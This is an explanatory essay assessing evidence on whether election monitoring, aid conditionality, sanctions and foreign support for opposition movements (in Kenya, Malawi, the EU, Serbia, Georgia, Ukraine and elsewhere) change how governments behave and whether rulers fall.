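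A government might also respond to observers by weakening the institutions that make elections fair. Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno tested this in *Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012) and found that monitoring by organisations willing to criticise was followed, on average, by declines in the rule of law, the quality of administration and press freedom. They argue that rulers who can no longer safely stuff ballot boxes control the courts and the media instead, which does more lasting damage.

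If they are right, good observers could leave a country worse off. Their evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence, because serious monitors may be more likely to go where a government is already becoming more repressive. The mechanism is still plausible. The Ghanaian results show that parties adapt within a single day, and a government has years between elections to adapt.

### Whose verdict?

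Selection bias affects comparisons between countries here too. Hyde reports that observers attended only 10% of elections with serious pre-election concerns about fraud before 1990, but 69% of such elections after that. Monitored elections may therefore look worse than others regardless of the observers' effect.

Judith Kelley's *Monitoring Democracy* (2012) examined the reports of many missions and the elections they covered. She found that observers are more reluctant to condemn an election after a violent campaign, perhaps for fear of causing more violence, and that the political interests of the organisations that send them also affect their verdicts. This is a particular problem for intergovernmental bodies, whose members include the governments they are judging. Kelley found that monitoring can improve elections, especially where there is domestic pressure for reform and outsiders have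 influence, but that cheating continued in many countries through several monitored elections.

Some observers imitate a professional mission in order to endorse a flawed election. Scholars call them shadow observers. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics led by Russia, has regularly praised its members' elections. When Belarus held its presidential election in 2020, the OSCE's election office stayed away because the invitation came too late. The Commonwealth's observers attended and called the vote open and competitive. Mass protests followed, so the praise evidently didn't convince many Belarusians. It may work better abroad, where people know less about the election and a government only needs to show that observers disagree.

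### When no one acts on the findings

Turkey's 2017 referendum on replacing its parliamentary system with a powerful presidency passed by 51.4% to 48.6%. *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018* quotes the OSCE's observers, who said that the vote took place on an "unlevel playing field", that they had faced obstruction during the opening of polling stations and the voting, and that a change to the rules on valid ballots broke the law. Their criticism didn't change the result, and the new presidency went ahead. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (Klimek, Aykaç and Thurner, 2023) found statistical signs of ballot stuffing and voter manipulation in 2023 similar to those in 2017 and 2018.

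Afghanistan's UN-backed Electoral Complaints Commission cancelled about a quarter of the ballots in the 2010 election, and 30 of the 249 seats changed hands. Callen and Long know of no candidate who faced criminal penalties, but losing a seat is itself a serious penalty. The threat of photographs may have worked partly because officials knew the commission could act on them.

Foreign governments have recently become less likely to respond. In July 2025, Reuters reported that the State Department had told American diplomats to avoid commenting on the fairness of foreign elections unless the United States had a clear and compelling interest in doing so. USAID, which helped pay for the Afghan experiment, has closed. Observers can still publish critical reports, but a government that cheats has less reason to worry about Washington's reaction.

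In countries where voters can already remove their leaders, observers may do some good even without any foreign reaction. Ofosu used the 2012 experiment in Ghana to study what politicians did after the election, and argues that those who had faced more intensive observation had a stronger incentive to respond to their constituents, because they couldn't rely on fraud to win the next election.

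## Do political conditions on aid change how governments behave?

Conditions on aid have won some large concessions, most clearly from poor African governments in the early 1990s and from countries that wanted to join the EU. But rulers have usually conceded what threatened them least, and some of the gains faded after governments received the reward.

### When does a ruler give way?

Suppose a donor threatens to withhold aid unless a president legalises opposition parties. If he considers only his own interests, he will comply when

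pL(1 − r) > c + qV

The left side is the loss he expects if he refuses. L is what the aid is worth to him, p is the probability that the donor carries out the threat, and r is the share of the loss that another patron would replace. The right side is the loss he expects if he complies. V is what holding on to power is worth to him, q is how much the reform raises his chance of losing it, and c covers any other losses, such as payments to allies who will now face competition.

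In the invented example below, the aid is worth 100, power is worth 500 and the other costs come to 5.

| Invented example | Expected loss if he refuses | Cost of complying | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legalise parties (p = 0.8, r = 0.25, q = 0.1) | 60 | 55 | Complies |
| The same, but the donor will probably relent (p = 0.4) | 30 | 55 | Refuses |
| The same, but another patron replaces half the aid (r = 0.5) | 40 | 55 | Refuses |
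| Hold a fair election (p = 0.8, r = 0.25, q = 0.5) | 60 | 255 | Refuses |

The bottom row shows why a ruler might agree to an election but not to a fair one. Even if the donor were certain to carry out its threat and the ruler had no other patron, he would lose only 100 by refusing. The donor might achieve more by asking for a concession that is easy for him to accept now but makes him easier to remove later, such as a presidential term limit.

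Aid without conditions could even make things worse. AidData's *Perceptions matter* compares such aid to oil revenue, which can help a government resist demands for democracy.

*Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, studies 35 governments that held elections but tilted them heavily in their own favour. It defines leverage as a government's vulnerability to outside pressure for democracy. Small, poor, aid-dependent states are the most vulnerable, and governments are less so if they have oil, a powerful ally, or something that Western governments want more than democracy. Linkage is the density of a country's ties to the West through trade, migration, education, media and organisations. Where linkage is high, abuses attract more attention abroad, and many people at home would suffer if their country became isolated. Levitsky and Way found that leverage without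 linkage produced inconsistent pressure, because Western governments reacted to blatant abuses such as a stolen election but overlooked subtler ones.

### Kenya and Malawi

Kenya and Malawi had high leverage and low linkage. Daniel arap Moi, Kenya's president since 1978, had made the country a one-party state by law in 1982. Western governments valued him as a Cold War ally, and the American navy used the port of Mombasa. By 1990, lawyers, clergy and opposition politicians were campaigning to legalise other parties, but Moi resisted. In November 1991, donors meeting in Paris froze new aid for six months, about $350 million according to most accounts, and asked for political and economic reform. In early December, Moi's party agreed to legalise opposition parties. Moi had withstood domestic protest for more than a year but gave way within about two weeks of the freeze, which is fairly good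 evidence that the freeze mattered.

Moi kept most of what he needed to win, including control of the state broadcaster and the local administration, and an electoral commission he had appointed. In December 1992 he won the presidency with 36% of the vote, while his three main opponents shared 63%. His party won 100 of the 188 elected seats in parliament. Ethnic attacks in the Rift Valley, which a parliamentary committee linked to politicians in the ruling party, had killed more than a thousand people by the end of 1993. Donors still resumed aid in 1993.

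Donors froze aid again in 1997, over corruption, and in 1999 Moi placated them by putting Richard Leakey, a conservationist who had co-founded an opposition party, in charge of the civil service. Leakey lost the post in 2001. But the reforms of the early 1990s had limited presidents to two terms, which barred Moi from standing in 2002. The opposition united behind Mwai Kibaki, who beat Moi's chosen successor by 62% to 31%. The donors' earlier condition contributed to this change of government, but it came ten years later than they had presumably hoped.

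In Malawi, Hastings Banda was president for life, and his party had been the only legal one since 1966. Catholic bishops criticised his rule in a letter that priests read out in churches in March 1992, and strikes and riots followed. In May, donors suspended all new aid except humanitarian relief. Banda first responded by holding another one-party election in June. Only one candidate stood in 45 of the 141 seats, and the government claimed a turnout of 80% when it was probably about half that. The donors didn't accept this as reform. In October he agreed to a referendum on allowing other parties, and nearly two-thirds of voters backed the change in June 1993. Bakili Muluzi defeated him in the presidential election of May 1994, and Banda accepted the result.

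Banda kept control of state radio during the referendum campaign, and he had an armed youth movement until the army disarmed it in December 1993. He probably agreed to the vote because he expected to win it, so he underestimated q. Malawi was also poorer than Kenya and in a severe drought, which made the aid harder to do without. Muluzi's main advantage over Kenya's opposition in 1992 was that Malawi's opposition was less divided. The donors had little to do with that, so part of the difference between the two outcomes was luck.

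### Before and after the Cold War

Kenya and Malawi gave way just after the Soviet Union had stopped competing for African allies. Thad Dunning's *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004) tested whether the timing mattered by reanalysing an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. Countries that received more aid became slightly more democratic over the whole period, but when he split it, the effect appeared only after the Cold War. He argues that during the Cold War, Western governments could not credibly threaten an ally that might turn to Moscow. In the formula, this means that p rose and r fell when the Cold War ended.

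The explanation is plausible, but Dunning's test doesn't separate it from other changes at the time. Apartheid was ending, many African economies were in crisis, and protesters had just watched one-party rule collapse in eastern Europe. Dunning also measured aid rather than threats to withdraw it, and had only a few years of data after the Cold War.

*Aid Is Not Oil* extends the comparison to developing countries between 1973 and 2010. Aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change during the Cold War but not, on average, after it. Strategically important governments could still use aid to resist change. This supports Dunning's view of the Cold War, but aid can stop propping up dictators without making them reform.

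### The rotating EU presidency

None of these studies fully solves the selection problem, because donors still decide whom to reward. Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, used variation in aid that was unrelated to the recipients' conduct. EU governments take turns chairing the Council of the EU for six months, in an order set years in advance. The country that chairs from July to December has extra influence over the next year's aid budget, and its former colonies received more EU aid on average.

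The study covers aid from twenty of these presidencies, from 1986 to 2005. For example, Belgium chaired the Council in late 1993, so Rwanda, Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo should have received extra aid in 1994. The study then averaged each country's 1995 to 1998 scores on the Polity scale, which measures democracy, and on CIRI, a 14-point index of civil liberties and political rights.

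Carnegie and Marinov found that the extra aid improved both scores, but only briefly. According to Devpolicy's *Aid, democracy and rights* (2013), an account of an earlier version of the study, the gains faded as the aid tapered off, sooner for human rights than for democracy. Carnegie and Marinov credit the conditions attached to the money, partly because a ruler who behaves well only while a reward is on offer would improve quickly and relapse quickly. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure the mechanism. The gains could also have faded because aid-funded projects closed when the money ran out.

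The design depends on the link between the presidency and aid, which is weaker than it first appears. Iannantuoni (2021), in *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, a draft marked preliminary, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the average effect of about 16% more aid. The effect disappeared, as it should, for the January–June presidencies, which don't control the budget. But when she looked at each year separately, only the two French presidencies clearly favoured former colonies. After two of the three British presidencies, Britain's former colonies received less aid than those of other members. Of 109 former colonies, 49 got less aid after their former ruler's presidency than at other times, though few of these differences were statistically significant.

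Her figures also imply an F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, of about 6.5, or about 4.3 with control variables. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023), which draws on more than 60 replicated studies, recommends special tests when the F-statistic is below 10, but advises against rejecting a study for that reason alone. When Iannantuoni repeated the main analysis, she again found an improvement in the CIRI index, but no significant effect on Polity scores or a second human rights measure.

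She also calculated which countries contributed most to the link between presidencies and aid when she included the controls. They were the former colonies of Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, including Rwanda, Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia. With so few countries, coincidences can strongly affect the result. Belgium's 2001 presidency corresponds to scores for 2003 to 2006, when Burundi and Congo were emerging from war and holding elections, so their scores would probably have risen without extra EU aid. The aid may have briefly improved civil liberties, but the evidence that it improved democracy seems weak.

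An instrument based on divisions in the US House of Representatives gave the opposite result. Across 150 countries between 1972 and 2008, more American aid led to weaker political rights and stronger authoritarian government. Both results could be true if American aid, much of which went to Cold War allies, came with fewer political conditions than European aid did. But neither instrument varies the conditions, so this explanation is a guess.

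### The offer of EU membership

EU membership is the largest reward any donor has offered for political reform. It brings access to a huge market, the right to work abroad and large subsidies. *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood* (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz, 2008) studied 36 countries in eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean between 1988 and 2004. Countries became considerably more democratic when the EU offered membership in return for reform. Lesser offers, such as partnership agreements, had no reliable effect.

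The EU may have made the offer to countries that were going to reform anyway. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz controlled for economic development and for contact with democratic neighbours, but not for what the EU privately knew about a government's intentions. Slovakia is a useful test because its government was moving away from reform. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of eastern European countries chosen for membership talks because of the conduct of its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar. He didn't change course, but the EU's condition gave his opponents a strong argument and a reason to work together. At the 1998 election his party narrowly came first but couldn't form a majority, and a coalition that wanted to join the EU took over. Slovakia joined in 2004, along with the countries that had started talks before it.

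More recent evidence also favours large rewards. Kelemen and Knutsen cite Shyrokykh and Winzen (2025), whose research suggests that the EU promotes democracy in eastern Europe particularly well when it links reform to easier visas or accession talks. But a government may not want the reward enough. Georgia's leaders announced in late 2024 that they would put off accession talks until the end of 2028, so it isn't surprising that they did not give in when the EU suspended aid and visa privileges. Ukraine's government wanted membership badly and gave up far less when it restored the independence of its anti-corruption agencies in 2025.

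### Hungary and Poland after accession

EU membership is a permanent reward because the EU has no procedure for expelling a member. Hungary and Poland joined in 2004. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary used its two-thirds majority to rewrite the constitution and the electoral law, and extended its control over courts and media. By 2020, V-Dem no longer classified the country as a democracy. Poland's Law and Justice party, which took office in 2015, brought the constitutional court and the body that nominates judges under its influence.

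The EU's treaties allow it to suspend a member's voting rights, but all the other governments must first agree that the country has seriously violated the EU's values. Hungary and Poland could protect each other, so there was almost no chance of suspension. In 2020 the EU adopted a rule that lets a weighted majority of governments withhold money instead. It used the rule in December 2022 to freeze €6.3 billion meant for Hungary, and it held back other funds under separate rules. Hungary passed a judicial reform in 2023. That December, the European Commission released about €10 billion of the other funds, the day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Hungary not to block accession talks with Ukraine. The Commission said that Hungary had met the conditions for that money, but the European Parliament disagreed and sued the Commission.

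In Poland, the European Commission held up about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money. The government abolished a disciplinary chamber for judges but kept most of its other changes to the courts. Voters voted the government out in October 2023, and the Commission released the money early in 2024, before the new government had passed most of the legal reforms it promised. The frozen money was an issue in the campaign, but nobody has shown that it decided the election.

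The EU studies therefore suggest only that the offer of membership changed laws and helped opposition parties win power, and that it stopped working as an incentive once countries joined. Donors could spread rewards over time so that a government always has something left to lose. The EU's 2020 rule partly does this, since members still receive money every year.

### Rewards for good scores

The United States built a similar incentive into the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an aid agency that Congress created in 2004. The MCC offers grants, often worth hundreds of millions of dollars, to poor countries that have already met its standards. It compares each country with others of similar income on about twenty indicators from outside organisations such as Freedom House and the World Bank. Under its later rules, a country has to pass at least half of the indicators, including the one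 on corruption, and reach a minimum score for either political rights or civil liberties.

Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc (2006) compared countries poor enough to qualify for aid from the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) with countries that weren't, before and after the MCC's creation. The potential recipients improved on about 25% more indicators than the others. This suggests the MCC had an effect, but the poorer countries may already have been on a different trend, and the study covered only the agency's first years. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2012) added a further comparison and found that the MCC improved control of corruption. The effect was strongest soon after the MCC was announced and weakened as governments became less sure when the money would arrive and how much there would be.

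Both studies provide more evidence on governance than on democracy. A finance minister can simplify business registration without threatening the president's hold on power, so the formula predicts faster progress on regulation than on fair elections.

The MCC can also stop a grant. After Malawian police killed about twenty people during protests in July 2011, it froze a $350 million electricity project. President Bingu wa Mutharika did not give way before he died in office in April 2012. The MCC restored the grant that June, after his successor, Joyce Banda, had begun to reverse his policies. As in Slovakia, the money was more useful as a reward for the next government than as pressure on the one in power.

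### Sanctions for political abuses

Governments also impose sanctions over rigged elections and repression. Dursun Peksen and Cooper Drury found in 2010 that sanctions tend to make the countries they target less democratic. But governments impose sanctions for many reasons, including nuclear weapons and terrorism. In *Are Democratic Sanctions Really Counterproductive?* (2015), Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman separated sanctions with the stated aim of promoting democracy from the rest. In authoritarian countries between 1990 and 2010, sanctions in general were not associated with rising democracy scores, but democratic sanctions were. Democratic sanctions were also associated with a higher chance that the leader or the regime would fall.

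Von Soest and Wahman's companion study found that Western governments tend to impose democratic sanctions on regimes that are already vulnerable, which could explain part of the link. These sanctions also often follow coups, after which many military rulers hold elections.

Corda and Cassani studied donors' combined use of sanctions and aid in 29 episodes in Africa between 2000 and 2023 in which a free or partly free country was becoming more autocratic. Neither sanctions nor increases in democracy aid had a detectable effect alone. Together they were associated with a slower decline or a recovery, but the effect was statistically significant only when aid per person rose by about 65% or more in a year.

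The estimates imply that sanctions combined with a 65% rise in aid improve a country's yearly change on the 100-point Electoral Democracy Index by about 4.6 points, while sanctions combined with a halving of aid worsen it by about 9.4 points. The largest fall of any country in 2025 was 10 points, so effects this large are hard to believe given how small the aid budgets are.

A likely problem is that aid also rises when a government has already agreed to reform. The researchers count support for elections as democracy aid. If a junta agrees to hold an election next year, donors will pay for it, and the country's score will rise when the vote takes place. The researchers lagged aid by a year, but that doesn't help when donors know about the election in advance. They also used two methods to correct for how donors choose whom to sanction. These reduced the combined effect by between a quarter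 and two-fifths, but neither corrects for how donors choose where to increase aid.

Their account of Malawi makes the idea more credible. In the early 2000s Muluzi, who had beaten Banda, tried to stay in office beyond his two-term limit. Donors suspended support for the government's budget and moved resources to churches, trade unions and human rights groups that opposed him. These groups organised protests and built a broad coalition, and the attempt failed. Domestic opponents were mainly responsible for stopping him, and many of them would have resisted without the donors' help. But the donors avoided punishing the government's opponents along with the government.

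### Do selective enforcement and rival patrons defeat conditions?

Critics say that donors punish weak countries and excuse useful ones. Von Soest and Wahman's companion study supports them. It found that Western governments were more likely to impose sanctions on poor countries with few ties to the world economy, and on those that didn't share the West's international agenda, especially after disputed elections, when the case for action was less clear than after a coup. Corda and Cassani count 180 cases of democracy sanctions between 1990 and 2018, 104 of them against African targets.

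Donors can reasonably decline to apply pressure in a particular case where it is unlikely to work, since sanctions on a large oil exporter may achieve nothing. But a pattern of selective pressure has costs. Rulers who consider themselves useful to donors will expect forgiveness, and those whom donors do punish can tell their citizens that foreigners are applying double standards. Consistency does not guarantee success either. Donors enforced their conditions firmly against Banda, but the outcome still depended on him misjudging his own popularity.

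The other main criticism is that China, Russia and the Gulf states now replace the support that Western governments withdraw. After Western governments imposed sanctions on Belarus over its 2020 election, Russia lent it money and Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power. Corda and Cassani tested this idea in Africa using each country's trade with China, Russia, Türkiye, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. More trade was not associated with faster democratic decline. This only partly answers the criticism, because trade is a poor measure of the loans, weapons and security guarantees that a threatened ruler needs most.

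Rulers sometimes refuse political conditions even when nobody else can replace what they lose. Cambodia banned its main opposition party in 2017, and in 2020 the EU responded by withdrawing trade preferences from about a fifth of its imports from Cambodia. China could invest more, but it could not easily buy the clothes that Cambodia sold to Europe. The government still refused to restore the party, which had won about 44% of the vote in both 2013 and 2017. The prime minister, Hun Sen, might well have lost his job if he had legalised it, so the EU would have needed a much larger threat to change his decision.

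Great-power rivalry probably makes both problems worse, because donors become more reluctant to offend a government that a rival is courting. An essay from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, compares the present to the 1980s, when aid served mainly as a tool of Cold War competition. Dunning's evidence suggests that aid did least for democracy in Africa during that period.

The United States has also cut much of the aid it could have threatened to withhold. According to the Atlantic Council's *Democracy, dealmaking, and stability* (2026), the United States spent more than $338 million on democracy, human rights and governance in Africa in fiscal year 2023, and the closure of USAID and other cuts have hit African countries disproportionately hard. Governments that lost their grants regardless of how they behaved also have less reason to believe that reform would protect future ones.

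## Did outside support cause the electoral revolutions in Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine?

Outside support helped the opposition in all three countries, but it probably doesn't explain why the rulers fell. Foreign money was most useful for exposing stolen elections. It did little to make police and soldiers stand aside, which mattered most once crowds were on the streets.

In an electoral revolution, mass protest after a rigged vote forces the ruler out. Journalists called several of these revolutions "colour revolutions", after symbols such as the orange worn by Ukraine's opposition.

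### Serbia, 2000

Slobodan Milošević, who had dominated Serbia since the late 1980s, called an early election for September 2000. Eighteen opposition parties backed one candidate, Vojislav Koštunica, and their own count showed that he had won outright. The electoral commission said he had won less than half the vote and needed a runoff. Miners went on strike, and on 5 October hundreds of thousands of people protested in Belgrade. Some set fire to the federal parliament, the police and army stood aside, and Milošević conceded the next day.

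*Structure and Example in Modular Political Phenomena* (Beissinger 2007) reports that the American government is said to have spent $41 million on civic groups opposed to Milošević. One was Otpor ("Resistance"), a student movement that used pranks, stickers and non-violent protest to make the regime look beatable. The US government also put up transmitters around Serbia's borders and ran its aid from an office in Budapest. Serbs campaigned, counted the votes and organised the strikes. Western sanctions and eleven weeks of NATO bombing over Kosovo in 1999 had also put much more pressure on the regime than any grant.

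### Georgia, 2003

In November 2003, the official results of Georgia's parliamentary election put the bloc that supported President Eduard Shevardnadze first, but an exit poll and a parallel vote count put Mikheil Saakashvili's party first. On 22 November, Saakashvili and his supporters burst into parliament carrying roses and met almost no resistance from the police. Shevardnadze resigned the next day.

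That spring, the financier George Soros's foundation had paid for Georgian activists to visit Otpor in Belgrade. Within days of their return they founded Kmara ("Enough"), which grew from 20 students to about 3,000 members. The foundation's Georgian branch supported Kmara out of a $350,000 election programme, and the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that trains parties and election monitors, helped opposition groups. There is no agreed total for foreign spending. The protest's leaders were Georgian politicians who had belonged to Shevardnadze's party until it fell apart in 2001 and 2002.

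### Ukraine, 2004

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, wanted his prime minister, Viktor Yanukovych, to succeed him. The challenger, Viktor Yushchenko, was a former prime minister whom Kuchma had dismissed. In the November runoff, the official result gave Yanukovych a lead of about 3 points, while the most credible exit poll gave Yushchenko a lead of about 8. Yushchenko's supporters occupied Independence Square in Kyiv, known as the Maidan, for more than two weeks, and the crowds may have reached a million.

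*Importing Revolution* (McFaul, 2006) reports that Ukrainian interior ministry troops armed themselves to clear the square a week into the protest, but sympathisers in the intelligence services warned the organisers, army commanders promised to protect the crowd, and Kuchma called off the operation. The Supreme Court annulled the result on 3 December, and Yushchenko won the repeat vote by 52% to 44%.

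The American government had spent $65 million promoting democracy in Ukraine in the preceding years, according to Beissinger, though much of this was unrelated to the election. Yushchenko's campaign alone cost an estimated $100 million or more, and most of its money came from Ukrainian businesses (Way 2008, *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions*). Way also cites an estimate that foreign money made up only 2% of the resources of Pora, Ukraine's equivalent of Otpor. That figure comes from a chapter by Pora's leaders, who had good reason to present the movement as home-grown.

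### What foreign money did in Ukraine

McFaul first identified the domestic conditions that made the revolution possible, then asked what outsiders had contributed to each. He interviewed more than 100 people. The table summarises his findings.

| What the revolution needed | What outsiders did | How much it mattered, according to McFaul |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of fraud | Paid for almost all of the exit poll and much of the domestic monitoring, and sent observers | The West's main contribution |
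| News the government didn't control | Funded the website *Ukrainska Pravda* and trained journalists | Significant |
| A united opposition | Trained party organisers | Some help, hard to measure |
| Crowds on the Maidan | Helped to train youth activists | Largely domestic |
| An unpopular ruler | Shunned Kuchma abroad | Indirect, hard to document |
| Divided security forces | Warned the government against violence | Little direct effect |

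Some of the outside support failed. One American-funded project trained about 100,000 polling-station officials and 5,000 of their superiors, but the Central Election Commission still certified the false result. The domestic monitors' parallel count didn't expose the fraud in the runoff, because officials had falsified the votes at the polling stations, and the monitors never published the count. Protesters instead relied on the exit poll, and the court relied on hundreds of detailed reports from observers and party representatives.

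McFaul's interviews are a weakness as well as a strength, because many were with aid officials, the groups they funded and Yushchenko's allies. Aid officials had a reason to exaggerate their contribution, while Ukrainian activists had a reason to play it down, so the bias could go either way. In *Ukraine Imports Democracy* (2007), the published version of this research, McFaul concluded that outside aid had a direct causal role, but that such efforts fail unless people in the country already want democratic change.

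Way disagrees about what would have happened without the aid. He thinks Yushchenko's campaign, which had $100 million, could have paid for its own exit polls. That is true, but many voters would have trusted a poll less if Yushchenko had paid for it, and he couldn't have bought the verdict of foreign observers. This is the strongest argument that outside support made a difference in Ukraine, though nobody can show that the crowds would have stayed home without it.

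### A campaign method or the power of example?

In *International diffusion and postcommunist electoral revolutions*, Valerie Bunce and Sharon Wolchik (2006) attribute the revolutions largely to a method for winning and defending elections. Opponents unite behind one candidate, register voters, get them to the polls, monitor the vote and, if necessary, protest. Bunce and Wolchik trace this method from the Philippines in 1986 and Chile in 1988 to Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia in 1996–98. Activists and donors then took it to Croatia, Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. By their count, opponents succeeded in eight postcommunist countries, 40% of those where they might have. On this account, outside support matters because experienced activists and the organisations that fund them pass on skills that a new opposition lacks.

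Beissinger puts more weight on imitation. Once Serbs had removed Milošević, Georgians and Ukrainians could believe that the same was possible at home. Each success encouraged protest in places where conditions were less favourable. Kyrgyzstan's 2005 protests never exceeded about 15,000 people, and the president fled only after they turned violent.

To test this, Beissinger examined 29 seriously flawed elections in postcommunist countries between 2000 and 2006. Protest was more likely where local activists referred to revolutions elsewhere or foreigners were helping them. The link is unlikely to be due to chance, but causation may partly run the other way, since activists who already plan to protest have the most reason to cite foreign examples and seek foreign help. The finding also doesn't show whether either factor helped protests succeed.

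### Weak rulers

Way thinks both accounts exaggerate how much the revolutions spread from country to country. He compares them to cars lining up at a petrol station, where each driver is more likely to have run out of petrol than to be copying the others. He thinks a ruler's survival depends on the country's ties to the West and on the strength of the ruler's organisation. That strength can come from a disciplined ruling party, security forces that have won a major conflict, or control of the country's wealth.

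Georgia had none of these. The state had lost territory to separatists in the early 1990s, the ruling party had collapsed, and the interior minister later admitted that the police had gone three months without pay. Serbia had lost four wars, and its government owed state employees wages. Ukraine's security forces were better paid and defended government buildings, which Way thinks is why the opposition there needed such large crowds.

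Critics replied that regime weakness can't be the whole explanation. In *Debating the Color Revolutions* (2009), an exchange in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bunce and Wolchik pointed out that even very weak regimes can last for years. They argued that opposition unity, ambitious campaigns and vote monitoring gave voters a reason to turn out and choose the opposition. Beissinger objected in the same exchange that weakness doesn't explain why the revolutions looked so alike or why attempts spread so quickly. Way (2009) accepted that diffusion played a part but didn't think it was necessarily the most important factor.

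These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they partly answer different questions. Way's theory better explains which rulers were vulnerable, and his critics' theories better explain when and how people challenged them.

### The attempts that failed

The failed attempts are the best test of these explanations. In the table, the protest sizes up to 2006 come from Beissinger, and the 2020 figure is a rough one based on press estimates.

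| Election | Largest protest | What the security forces did | Did the ruler fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, 2000 | 600,000 | Stood aside | Yes |
| Armenia, February 2003 | 25,000 | Suppressed the protests | No |
| Georgia, 2003 | 100,000 | Stood aside | Yes |
| Ukraine, 2004 | 1,000,000 | Split | Yes |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2005 | 15,000 | Gave way | Yes |
| Azerbaijan, 2005 | 20,000 | Broke up the protests | No |
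| Belarus, 2006 | 20,000 | Broke up the protests | No |
| Belarus, 2020 | Over 100,000 | Stayed loyal | No |

The security forces' behaviour matches the outcome in every row, but crowd size doesn't. This supports Way's argument, although soldiers may desert a ruler because they already expect him to lose.

Belarus in 2006 is the hardest case for those who stress the opposition's methods or the example of earlier revolutions. Opponents of President Alexander Lukashenko united behind one candidate, Alyaksandr Milinkevich. They had a youth movement modelled on Otpor, advice from Serbian, Slovak and Ukrainian activists, a symbolic colour and a tent camp, but they failed to attract mass support. The state controlled about 80% of the economy and employed many people on short-term contracts, so people risked their livelihoods by joining the opposition, and businesses could not safely fund it.

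Armenia and Azerbaijan also fit Way's account, but for different reasons. Armenia's forces had won the war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 1994 and included veterans willing to use violence against protesters. Azerbaijan lost that war, but its government had oil money to pay its police and allies. This flexibility is a problem for the theory, because if any one of several strengths can save a ruler, it is easy to find one in hindsight for each ruler who survived.

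The theory has a mixed record on later events. In 2008, Way named Belarus and Armenia as especially vulnerable, because neither had a strong ruling party. Armenia's leader, Serzh Sargsyan, resigned in 2018 after mass protests. But Moldova's Communists, whom Way considered the closest thing to a strong ruling party in the former Soviet Union, lost power in 2009.

In August 2020, the official result of Belarus's presidential election gave Lukashenko 80% of the vote against Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya. She had entered the race after the authorities jailed her husband, a popular blogger who had planned to run. Volunteers collected photographs of ballots from voters to show that the result was false, and the protests were far larger than in 2006. Police detained about 7,000 people in the first few days. Some officers resigned, but no important unit changed sides, and Vladimir Putin announced that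 Russia had a police reserve ready to help. Belarusians had by then done, mostly on their own, what the foreign trainers had hoped for in 2006, but they lost because the security forces stayed loyal to Lukashenko.

Milošević survived the winter of 1996–97, when hundreds of thousands of Serbs protested for 88 days over stolen local elections. By the time he fell in 2000, he had lost the war over Kosovo and much of his money, the opposition had united, Otpor had formed and American funding had arrived. So many things changed that we can't isolate the effect of the $41 million. Way's view that bombing and sanctions weakened the regime more than Otpor did seems plausible, since they left the state short of money to pay its employees and keep its supporters loyal.

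### Why successes alone mislead

In a 2005 article, McFaul compared Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine and found that they shared, among other things, an unpopular ruler, a united opposition, and the ability to show quickly that the official result was false. He used John Stuart Mill's rule that a necessary cause must be present in every case. This rule can eliminate possible causes, but it can't show that the remaining ones mattered. For example, it wouldn't eliminate the time of year, because all three countries voted in the autumn.

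Successful cases alone also can't show how often a method works. Of the 29 flawed elections Beissinger studied, 14 led to protests, and the ruler fell in four of those. Eight of the protests drew at least 15,000 people, including the four that succeeded. Mass protest after a stolen election therefore worked half the time in these cases, but someone who studied only Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan would conclude that it always works.

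Bunce and Wolchik (2010) later addressed this problem in *Defeating Dictators* by comparing eleven elections between 1998 and 2008, of which the opposition won five and lost six. They concluded that the main difference was whether the opposition had used the new campaign methods. This is much better evidence than a list of successes, but the selection problem remains in another form. Campaigning in every town is easier when the police don't arrest the organisers and businesses can pay for the buses, so ambitious campaigns may be partly a sign that the regime was already weak.

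Rulers also learned from the successes. Beissinger describes how governments in Russia, Belarus and elsewhere began to restrict foreign-backed groups and stop protests before they grew. A method that worked in 2000 or 2004 may therefore have been less likely to work by 2006, even in a country with similar conditions. Bunce and Wolchik suggested in 2006 that the wave of electoral revolutions might be over.

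### Did the gains last?

In all three countries, democracy improved and then lost much of the ground it had gained. The Electoral Democracy Index scores below are rounded.

Serbia gained the most at first. Its score roughly doubled, from about 30 in Milošević's last years to about 60 soon after he fell. In 2003 an assassin killed Zoran Djindjić, the prime minister who had led the uprising, but the country stayed fairly democratic for another decade. The score then fell below 40 under Aleksandar Vučić, Milošević's former information minister, who became prime minister in 2014 and president in 2017. After a station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad in November 2024 and killed 16 people, students led some of the largest protests in Serbia's history.

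Georgia's score rose less after its revolution, from about 40 to about 50. Saakashvili cut petty corruption, but he also concentrated power, and in 2007 his police broke up opposition protests and shut a critical television station. The score made a larger gain, to the mid-60s, after his party lost the 2012 election and he accepted defeat. The winning party, billionaire Bidzina Ivanishvili's Georgian Dream, has since reversed most of that progress. It imprisoned Saakashvili in 2021, passed a law against foreign-funded groups in 2024 and claimed victory in a disputed election that October. Georgia's score fell by another 8 points in 2025.

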